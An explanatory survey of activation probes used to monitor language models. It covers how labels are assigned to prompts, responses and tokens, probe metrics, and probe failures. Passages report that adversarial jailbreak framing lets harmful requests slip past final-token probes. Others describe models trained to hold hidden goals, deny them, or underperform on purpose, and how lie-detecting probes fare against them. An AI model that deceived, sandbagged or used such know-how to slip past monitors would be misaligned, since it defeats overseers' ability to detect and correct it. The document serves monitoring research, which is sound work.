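# Label granularity for activation probes: labelling prompts, responses and tokens

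## What a probe reads and what a label covers

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, and uses them to score the text for some property. The property might be whether the text contains a harmful request, a deceptive answer or an invented fact. Probes learn from labelled examples, and a label can cover a whole prompt, a whole response, a short run of words or a single token. The amount of text one label covers is its granularity, which affects how much the labels cost, what a probe can learn from them, and whether high scores fall on the words that have the property.

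Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what the layers of a neural network represent. Probes are now also used as safety tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that led to probes for cyberattack requests in the public versions of its Gemini models. Probes are attractive mostly because they add little computation. A model already computes its activations to generate text, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, estimates this extra work at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model on the same token takes about 8 billion operations.

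### Tokens, activations and the linear probe

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector called an activation, usually a list of several thousand numbers. A 200-token answer yields 200 vectors per layer, and whoever builds the probe has to choose which layer or layers to use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, after comparing layers on their training data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used the layer 95% of the way through the same model. Cunningham and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers together.

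A linear probe scores token i like this:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the activation at token i, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h_i. The dot product multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The offset b shifts this total, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −3 becomes 0.05. For example, if the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and the offset is −1, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and the score is about 0.38.

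Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which for a score p is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0. On a negative example, a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.92 and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the total. The probe produces a score for each token i, but a person or a judging model may have supplied only a single 0 or 1 for the entire answer.

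### Earlier text only

The activation h_i is closer to a description of all the text up to and including token i than of token i alone. Through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, it draws on all the earlier tokens but none of the later ones. This makes streaming possible, where a probe scores each token as the model generates it. The probe in Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) updates three kinds of score at every token, for the intent of the user's query, the safety of the response and the risk of hallucination.

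A token's label always depends on the text before it as well as the token itself. Whether the digits "62" in "1962" are wrong, for example, depends on the person and the event named earlier. Harm is even harder to label token by token, since it often builds up over a phrase or a paragraph. Ant Group's team give this as a reason to distrust labels on isolated tokens. For their own benchmark, they judged each response repeatedly, adding one sentence each time, to find where it first became unsafe.

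The model computes a token's activation without seeing later text, but the activation can still hold information about that text. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for dialogue whose harm is implicit, starts from the observation that hidden states can hold information about the continuation that the visible words do not reveal. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on the last few tokens before the answer predict whether the model will get a problem right. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe on the last prompt token that learns from judges' verdicts on the response, so its labels concern text that did not exist when the model computed the activation. This is a legitimate prediction task, but its results can easily mislead. With 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, the probe could fit any labels, so the researchers counted only accuracy on held-out examples and reran everything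 200 times with shuffled labels for comparison.

The same rule causes a problem for coarse labels. Suppose two exchanges open with identical harmless text, then one turns harmful and the other doesn't. The activations are identical throughout the shared opening, so any probe must give both exchanges the same scores there, but one exchange is labelled 1 and the other 0. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary training would push these scores towards 0.5, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

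### One biography, three labels

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ada Norling, an astronomer made up for this example, and the model answers in 200 tokens. Everything in the answer is true except the date she joined an observatory, which is given as "14 June 1962". The year should be 1967. The date occupies tokens 118 to 121, which are "14", "June", "19" and "62".

The prompt's harmfulness label is correctly 0. The label covers only the request, so it would still be 0 if the model had invented her whole career.

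The response's label for "contains an invented fact" is 1, which is also correct, but an answer with twenty false dates would get the same label, and the label doesn't show where the error is. If someone copies it to every token as training data, 200 tokens are labelled positive even though 199 of them are fine. The label also depends on the exact question, since a rater asked whether the biography was broadly accurate would probably pass it.

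Labelling the date as a span, a run of neighbouring tokens, makes four tokens positive and 196 negative. This is much more accurate, though "14", "June" and "19" are all correct. Obeso and colleagues describe the same problem with the span "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Labelling single tokens would leave "62" as the only positive. Even this label doesn't record what the error is, such as that the year is five years too early, or that it belongs to her appointment and not her birth. Some errors can't be assigned to any particular token. If the observatory and the date were both real but belonged to a colleague's career, no single item would be invented. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are relational in this way.

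In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. One sentence gives a man's birth date correctly but his birthplace wrongly, so even a single label for that sentence would cover both a true fact and a false one. The biographies average 120 labelled units each, of which about 18 (15%) are hallucinated. (The share would be higher without neutral words such as "he" and "on", which count as correct units.) At that rate, a label for "contains an error" would probably be 1 for nearly every biography, which would give a probe very little to learn from.

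### Labelled, scored, acted on

Whoever builds a monitor must decide what text each label covers, what text gets its own score, and what an alarm acts on. An alarm can act on the next token, the rest of the answer, the request, or the user's whole task. "Token-level probe" can refer to any of these decisions, and the unit of text chosen for each often differs within a single system.

Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges and score every token, and in streaming use one flag blocks everything after it. If a monitor for invented facts were built the same way and scored all 200 tokens of Norling's biography, it might cross its threshold at token 121 and stop the answer there. The reader would lose 79 tokens of accurate biography because of one token's score, from a probe trained only on labels for whole responses.

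Obeso and colleagues label spans such as names and dates, and their probe scores each token. In a question-answering test, though, one token above the threshold makes the system drop the entire answer and reply that it doesn't know. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the label for the query score belongs to the user's query, but the evaluation averages the score over every token of the model's response. Kramár and colleagues have the simplest arrangement, in which a prompt has one label and receives one score. If the score passes a threshold, a safeguard can run in place of the normal reply.

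Using labels that cover a different unit from the one the probe reads is often the only practical option and isn't necessarily a mistake, but it changes what good results can show. *Run One, Get Two* (2026), on streaming safety checks for models that run locally, warns that a checker with labels only on final tokens may judge finished responses accurately but miss unsafe content early on. A streaming monitor that catches this content only once the response is finished is too late to be useful. *ADTGuard* (2026) says the same mismatch between response labels and token predictions is common among streaming detectors.

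The unit of action also affects the false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. A monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm during one harmless task, so an error rate that is acceptable per check can be unusable per task. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one.

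In practice, even "stop at this token" is not exact. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that runs probes inside live systems. A probe can read the last prompt token or every generated token, and return a signal to continue, flag or abort. On vLLM, a widely used engine for serving models, an abort takes effect at least one token late, so Norling's reader would see the "62" and at least the token after it.

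### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

Two metrics appear throughout the research on probes. AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives a monitor catches when its threshold allows only a chosen share of negatives to raise an alarm.

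Ten biographies, five of which contain a false date, are enough to show the difference. Two probes each rank all ten from highest score to lowest.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | false | clean | false | false | false | clean | false | clean | clean | clean |
| Probe B | false | false | false | false | clean | clean | clean | clean | clean | false |

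There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one false and one clean biography. For probe A, the false biography at rank 1 ranks above all five clean ones, those at ranks 3, 4 and 5 rank above four each, and the one at rank 7 ranks above three. The total is 5 + 12 + 3 = 20 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.80. For probe B, four false biographies rank above all five clean ones and the fifth ranks above none, again giving 20 out of 25 and an AUROC of 0.80.

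If no false alarms are allowed, Probe A's threshold has to sit above rank 2, so it catches one false biography in five, a recall of 20%. Probe B's threshold can sit just below rank 4, so it catches four in five, or 80%. If one clean biography in five may raise an alarm, both probes catch 80%. The probes have the same AUROC, even though Probe B is much better for anyone who can't tolerate false alarms.

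Most monitors are in that position, because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers harmful traffic. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms daily. With a recall of 43%, the monitor catches 43 harmful requests, so roughly one alarm in 230 is real.

The 43% is the recall of the best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study, at a 1% false-positive rate. Their probes look for conversations where a lot is at stake, such as medical or financial advice, and had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets. The pattern also appears outside probes. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters and found an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of only 30% at the same false-positive rate. Two of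 the probes in that study differed by 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in recall. Gao's best monitor for high-stakes prompts, which combines activations with features of the text, reached an AUROC of 0.957 and a recall of 64% with the false-positive rate capped at 5%.

Both metrics also depend on what counts as an example. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives AUROC over whole responses and over single tokens. One rival training method scored slightly higher than Ant Group's own on responses (0.991 against 0.989) but clearly lower on tokens (0.919 against 0.948). An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it was computed over responses or tokens, and a response-level figure is weak evidence that the scores pick out the right tokens.

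The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues judge their probes unfit to act alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user, but promising as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a stronger model. Cunningham and colleagues built such a system and measured it on live traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

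## Labelling whole prompts as harmful

A prompt label covers only the request, so researchers can assign it before any model has answered. They take the label from the prompt's source dataset, generate prompts to fit a chosen label, or ask a language model to judge each prompt and have people check a sample.

### Labels taken over from a dataset

Inheriting labels takes almost no work because nobody has to read the prompts one by one. A researcher downloads AdvBench or HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and labels every prompt in them 1. Every prompt in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, gets a 0. Like earlier work on malicious prompts, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on labels of this kind. It used seven harmful collections and four harmless ones.

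Labelling prompts by their source collection makes "harmful" and "came from AdvBench" the same label. Collections differ in length, phrasing, punctuation and topic, and a probe can use any of these differences to classify its training examples correctly. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), for example, a probe on an early layer separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counts the most frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and finds that both overuse openly alarming wording, unlike the requests of real attackers. Both collections also contain more near-duplicates than a same-sized sample of school maths problems. If a researcher splits such a collection at random, near-copies of training prompts end up in the test set and inflate the measured accuracy.

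Some collections have more carefully chosen labels. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts with the same kinds of words. Its labels record whether a well-calibrated model should refuse each prompt. OR-Bench contains over a thousand prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's own moderation labelled safe. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that any result on that set is a result about those moderation labels.

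### Generated prompts and a model as judge

McKenzie and colleagues generated their training data instead. They target high stakes rather than harm, so even a frightened patient's innocent question counts. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for pairs of situations in the same domain and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, one school class discovers that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, and another is losing interest in its compost bin. They then asked GPT-4o to write a message that someone in each situation might send, and told it to keep the two messages as similar as possible.

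Next, GPT-4o rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and its confidence in each rating on the same scale. The researchers discarded messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, which left about 8,000. They had tried asking for high- and low-stakes prompts directly, but the results relied too heavily on particular words. The longer procedure reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. A classifier that only counts words still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, with "crisis" and "minor" among its most useful words. The researchers removed the messages that such words dominated.

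For testing, the team took six existing datasets, including medical notes, chatbot conversations and social media posts, and had GPT-4o label those too. Team members then scored 20 prompts from each dataset by hand, with two people on every prompt. Once the scores were converted to high or low, the human labels matched GPT-4o's 86.7% of the time (±8.7 points) and each other's 77.6% of the time (±14.1 points). GPT-4o's figure can be higher because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, any judge must match exactly one of them. They disagreed on about 22% of prompts, so no judge could have matched more than about 89% of the human labels, and GPT-4o came close to that ceiling. But the sample is small, the two error margins overlap, and only prompts that GPT-4o rated as clear-cut were included. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts require cultural knowledge, the figures fell to 75% and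 58%.

The best probe, trained only on the synthetic messages, had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the six outside datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. This is good generalisation, since the test data differ from the training data in length, vocabulary and format, and a classifier based on word statistics did far worse. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned the particular way GPT-4o labels high stakes. Live traffic would also include the ambiguous prompts that they removed.

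Hand-written tests showed that single words could still change the probe's output. The probe flagged a message from someone who had fetched a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Training on labelled prompts from the setting where the probe would run helped considerably, and as few as 32 prompts gave some improvement. Some errors come from missing context rather than from the probe, because the correct label can depend on facts that aren't in the prompt. For example, a request for a stock price is routine in most places but high-stakes if a trading firm acts on the answer.

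### Reading only the final token

A probe trained with one label per prompt needs to produce one score per prompt, usually from a single activation at the final prompt token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the first position whose activation can draw on the entire request. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a typical version, a linear probe that reads the model's state after the model has processed the input and before it generates its first token. The final prompt token depends on the chat template, the fixed markers that a system puts around the user's message.

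Probes already need little compute, and reading only one token reduces it further. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so a final-token probe needs roughly 8,192 multiplications per prompt, however long the prompt is. The score is also available early enough to block the answer before it starts. Training needs only one stored vector per prompt, but this saves little money, since McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

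It is less clear whether one token is enough. In the high-stakes study, the final-token probe was consistently poor, and probes that averaged or weighted all the tokens did best. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that the answer depends partly on the amount of training data. The study compared a final-token probe on one layer with a probe that reads every token and every layer. Both were used to judge whether statements were true, on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The final-token probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels and worse with more.

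### Harm, wording or source

Wang and colleagues trained the standard probe, a classifier on the last layer's activation at the final token. Its accuracy was at least 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but fell sharply on other collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, a collection of harmful prompts, fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.4% on AdvBench. It still classified 94.6% of the prompts in Dolly, a harmless collection, correctly because it labelled nearly everything harmless.

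These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they may exaggerate how much the probe failed to learn. Harmful prompts from a new source can score lower than the old ones but still above most harmless prompts. For example, Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's, although the AUROC on OR-Bench was between 0.67 and 0.84.

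*False Sense of Security* reports three controls that are harder to explain away. In the first, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the same-source tests, mostly above 95%, so high accuracy on such data doesn't require any information about meaning. In the second, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. A request about making a bomb became one about making bread, and the correct label became 0. In the third, GPT-4o rephrased these harmless sentences so that they no longer followed the original pattern. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

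| Model | Original AdvBench | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters or more of the harmless sentences when they were phrased like AdvBench prompts, and far fewer after rephrasing. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. But when the researchers asked the models themselves whether a prompt was safe, the answers were correct for at least 96.5% of prompts in every collection tested.

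Wang and colleagues conclude that shallow pattern learning is inherent to probing, because other layers and other types of classifier failed in similar ways. But they trained all these variants on the same inherited labels. The training data had no harmless examples phrased like AdvBench, so training didn't penalise a probe for relying on phrasing. The experiments are strong evidence against this way of labelling, but weaker evidence about what a probe could learn from better examples.

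Better training examples help. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts both contain alarming words, and tested them on types of prompt that were not in the training data. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, however, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes had still partly learned to detect how dangerous a request sounds. At the default threshold, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

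Wu and Wei take matched examples further with minimal pairs, which share as much text as possible apart from the part that decides the label. For example, one harmful request asks for a home printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes, and its twin asks about stage money. While generating the pairs, they tracked words that kept appearing on one side and had later pairs use them on the other. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes training data with similar pairs, which share vocabulary but differ in intent. Such pairs take more work to make than inherited labels, but they are a more informative test. On several public datasets, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model was close to a perfect score after 32 labels, which makes it hard to tell a good probe from a bad one.

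### The same requests in adversarial framing

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on the same harmful requests with and without adversarial framing, which is text written to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards. Like SafeSwitch, an earlier safety system, the probes compress the final prompt token's activation to 64 numbers and classify the result. Doda trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without the framing, they caught 95.0% of new harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark on Llama-3.1, 94.6% on Mistral and 95.0% on OLMo3. Adding the framing reduced detection to 72.2%, 86.9% and 63.6%, respectively.

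Unfamiliar data alone can't explain the drop, because the same probes caught at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Lowering the threshold to catch more harmful prompts would also add false alarms, which the probes already raised on 23.0%, 32.5% and 36.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts. In SafeSwitch, the component that produces refusals runs only if the probe fires, so it doesn't run when the probe misses a harmful prompt.

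Widening the probes did not consistently improve detection. When Doda increased them from 64 numbers to 1,024, detection rose by six points on Llama, barely changed on Mistral and fell by eight points on OLMo3. A geometric comparison suggests that framed prompts differ from harmless ones at the final token, but mostly in ways the 64-number probes discard. The average difference between plain harmful and harmless training prompts is a direction in activation space, and these probes preserve 9% to 13% of its squared length. For the difference between missed framed prompts and harmless ones, they preserve only 2.4% to 3.5%. A random direction in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, would keep about 1.6% on average.

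Doda next ran the same probes at every token of the prompts they had missed. In 279 of the 696 misses, Doda could locate the original request word for word inside the framing. Each of these requests scored above the threshold on at least one of its own tokens. On Llama, the highest score inside the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the final token of the prompt averaged 0.174. Plain harmful requests showed no such fall and still averaged at least 0.93 at the final token on Llama.

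Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt catches 100% of the framed requests, but it also flags 100% of XSTest's harmless prompts. On Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 for both harmless prompts and harmful requests. A high score on the request's tokens is therefore poor evidence that the probe has detected the harm. The probe learned only from final tokens, so its scores at other positions may mean little.

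Doda's alternative models how activations change over the course of the user's message. It first reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, here two, each with its own typical range of values. The score for a message of T tokens compares how well the two models fit it:

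s = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z_1, …, z_T)]

Here z_i is the reduced activation at token i. Dividing by T stops long messages from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda set the threshold on the plain training prompts, without using any framed ones.

| Model | Framed requests caught, final token | Framed requests caught, trajectory | XSTest false alarms, final token | XSTest false alarms, trajectory |
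|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught 236 of the 250 requests that the final-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3, with fewer false alarms. It used more of the activations but no finer labels. The experiment doesn't include harmless requests inside the same framing, so the model may be reacting to the framing itself. Wu and Wei's jailbreak dataset has this control, since both members of each pair use the same framing. Scores also rose with message length in most of the test sets, despite the division by T. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and leaves attacks designed to evade it to future work.

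### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The final token may also be a bad place to look for harm because the model's refusal may form there. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat template's closing markers. They had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions without those markers, which suggested that refusal forms at that point in the prompt.

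Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, which makes harm and refusal hard to separate on ordinary data, so the researchers looked at the exceptions. These requests grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the last token of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model had accepted lay close to refused harmful requests at the first position and close to harmless requests at the second. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern.

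A steering experiment supports this reading. The researchers computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The researchers then asked the model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

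If this is right, a final-token probe trained on plain prompts can do well by detecting that the model is about to refuse. It would then miss prompts that suppress refusal, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. This explanation would fit Doda's results, though Doda didn't test it. It can't explain everything in *False Sense of Security*, where probes failed about as badly on base models, which have had no safety training, as on the finished versions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also describes Latent Guard, a detector built from the harmfulness readings. On Qwen2, the paper reports that Latent Guard has 75% accuracy on prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

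If harmful and harmless examples tend to end differently, for instance with and without a full stop, a probe at the last token of the instruction can learn to detect the ending. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harm directions at that position for 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the instruction's final token explained the readings. The steering results don't depend on this kind of correlation alone, but anyone training a detector at that position should first match the endings of the harmful and harmless examples.

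### What one label per prompt leaves out

One of McKenzie and colleagues' hand-written test prompts asks for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people on the streets. The label 1 is correct for the whole prompt, but it doesn't show that the first half is harmless. Copying the label to every token would mark "Barcelona" as harmful. McKenzie and colleagues also found that embedding a high-stakes request in harmless text can lower the probe's score. Doda could compare the request with the surrounding text only because the original request was on file, and even then a search found it in only 40% of the missed prompts. Real traffic has no such original, so someone would have to mark the harmful words.

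The label also carries no information about the answer, as with Ada Norling's biography. In Wu and Wei's jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets, every example ends with the same refusal from the assistant, yet half of the labels are 1. These labels are correct for a probe that detects harmful requests but would be useless for one that detects harmful answers. The number of alarms from a prompt probe therefore shows how often people ask for something harmful, not how often the model provides it. Ant Group's team label the query and response separately in SingProbe's training data, so a single exchange can have a 1 for the request and a 0 for the refusal.

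## Labelling whole responses as deceptive

The wrong year in Ada Norling's biography is an error, but it is a lie only if the model had reason to believe the year was 1967 and wrote 1962 anyway. Researchers can't tell this from the 200 tokens of the answer alone, so they base the deception label on the instruction the model received, a judge's comparison of the response with known facts, or evidence of what the model believes. They then apply the label to the whole response, even if the deception is confined to one sentence or is an omission.

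### The instruction as the label

The easiest method is to tell a model to deceive and label whatever it writes as deceptive 1. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) labelled one of two datasets by instruction, so nobody had to read the answers to label them. Each system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation before the user writes, described a scenario and a true fact, then instructed Llama-3.1-70B to answer honestly, leave the fact out or make something up.

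Models don't always follow instructions, so some of these labels can be wrong. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) had models write a truthful and a deceptive answer to each prompt, and kept only the pairs that a judging model verified. About 10% of the prompts never yielded a usable pair.

A more serious problem is that a probe can use the prompt to predict the label. If every deceptive response follows an instruction to deceive, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting traces of that instruction in the response's activations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built one dataset with this flaw and one without it. They asked three models factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther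 or a medieval physician. In the first dataset, the system prompt perfectly predicts whether the answer is true. In the second, both answers follow the character's system prompt, and many of the eight published probes they tested failed. Part of the failure might be because the true answer follows a prompt that would rarely have led the model to write it.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers made three more datasets in which truth is negatively correlated with a property that usually accompanies it: how likely the text is, what the current character believes, or whether the answer follows instructions. In the instruction test, the user asks for the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, including probes trained on data in which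 the system prompt doesn't predict the label. Avoiding predictive system prompts is therefore not enough to stop probes from learning these correlates.

### Judges who read the response

A judge can label responses from a model that was not instructed to deceive, but judges disagree about what counts as deception. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) took 600 scenarios from DeceptionBench, a benchmark of situations with an incentive to deceive. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote a "thought" and a response for each scenario. Two specialists in AI deception independently labelled both texts. Their protocol defined deception as inventing facts, leaving out material risks, or using vague wording to hide a problem.

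Cai and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them answers "deceptive". A kappa of 0 means the annotators agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.870 for thoughts and 0.836 for responses, which is high for a concept this hard to define. But for responses about education it was only 0.554. The annotators agreed on 78.3% of those 120 responses, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Education accounted for about 26 of the 49 disagreements over responses. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from the simplification a teacher might use.

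The annotators settled all their disagreements through discussion. This gives every response a single label, but a probe trained on the education responses would still be learning from labels that two experts initially disputed about one time in five. The text that the label covers matters too. The annotators found 47.3% of the responses deceptive but only 39.5% of the thoughts, so in at least 47 scenarios a deceptive response followed a thought that they had labelled honest. (The thought is a self-report that the prompt asks for, so it may not match the model's actual reasoning.)

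Judging models are cheaper than experts, but their labels depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Scaling Trends*, Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 200 responses from a model trained under pressure to deceive. It labelled 57.5% of them deceptive when asked for a yes-or-no verdict, and 74.0% when given a stricter prompt that counted attempts to make the reader believe something the context doesn't support. One person then read the 33 disputed responses without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the stricter label on 28 of them. Many were partial omissions that GPT-4o had labelled truthful under the yes-or-no prompt. For the same model before this training, the figures were 23.5% and 30.0%, so in both cases the stricter prompt produced over a quarter more positive labels.

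A judge can also be too strict. Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini to label responses as honest, fabricated or omitting something, and hand-labelled 120 responses to check its ratings. The judge's ratings matched the hand labels 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. The judge sometimes found an omission because a response didn't repeat every detail of the true fact, even though it had everything the user needed. When a response contained both a fabrication and an omission, the judge sometimes recorded only the fabrication.

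### Evidence of what the model believes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) labels a response as a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement the model believes is false, which avoids judging intent. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief. First, the conversation may contain clear evidence, such as the output of a tool the model has just used. Second, the model may give one answer without pressure and another under pressure. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers required the same answer in ten out of ten neutral attempts. Third, training may have instilled the belief, as with a well-known fact or a hidden goal that researchers deliberately trained into the model.

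Most of their training data is labelled using evidence in the conversation or well-known facts, because such labels stay correct whichever model reads the transcript. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their 163,016 transcripts are wrong. They checked the labels against those of another model, Claude Fable 5, which applied a similar definition, so the figure measures agreement between models. The narrow definition probably helps as well, because it doesn't count misleading but true statements as falsehoods, which removes many of the cases the judges disagreed on.

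Belief labels can identify lies that no reader could spot. In one test, two specially trained models both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it, so only that model is lying. With the reasoning removed so that the transcripts had the same structure, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

These labels are only as reliable as the evidence about what the model believes. For a model trained to underperform at maths and deny it, the probe's AUROC was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label may be wrong rather than the probe, because the model may not believe it has the goal in that context. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93, which supports their explanation. But this kind of argument is risky, because if a low score can count as evidence against the label, it becomes hard to recognise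 when a probe has failed.

Role-play makes belief even harder to define. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the stance that the default assistant gives consistently across five sampled answers, with no incentive to lie. By that standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says in character that the Earth is flat. They chose this standard for a practical reason: users see the same false content whatever produced it. In *Telling FIBS*, belief can change with the context. One of the trained models steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company but behaves normally with free users. When it denied the goal to free users, a probe flagged only 2% of the denials, and the researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona doesn't "believe" it has the goal. Both definitions are usable, but they can lead to opposite labels for the same role-played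 sentence.

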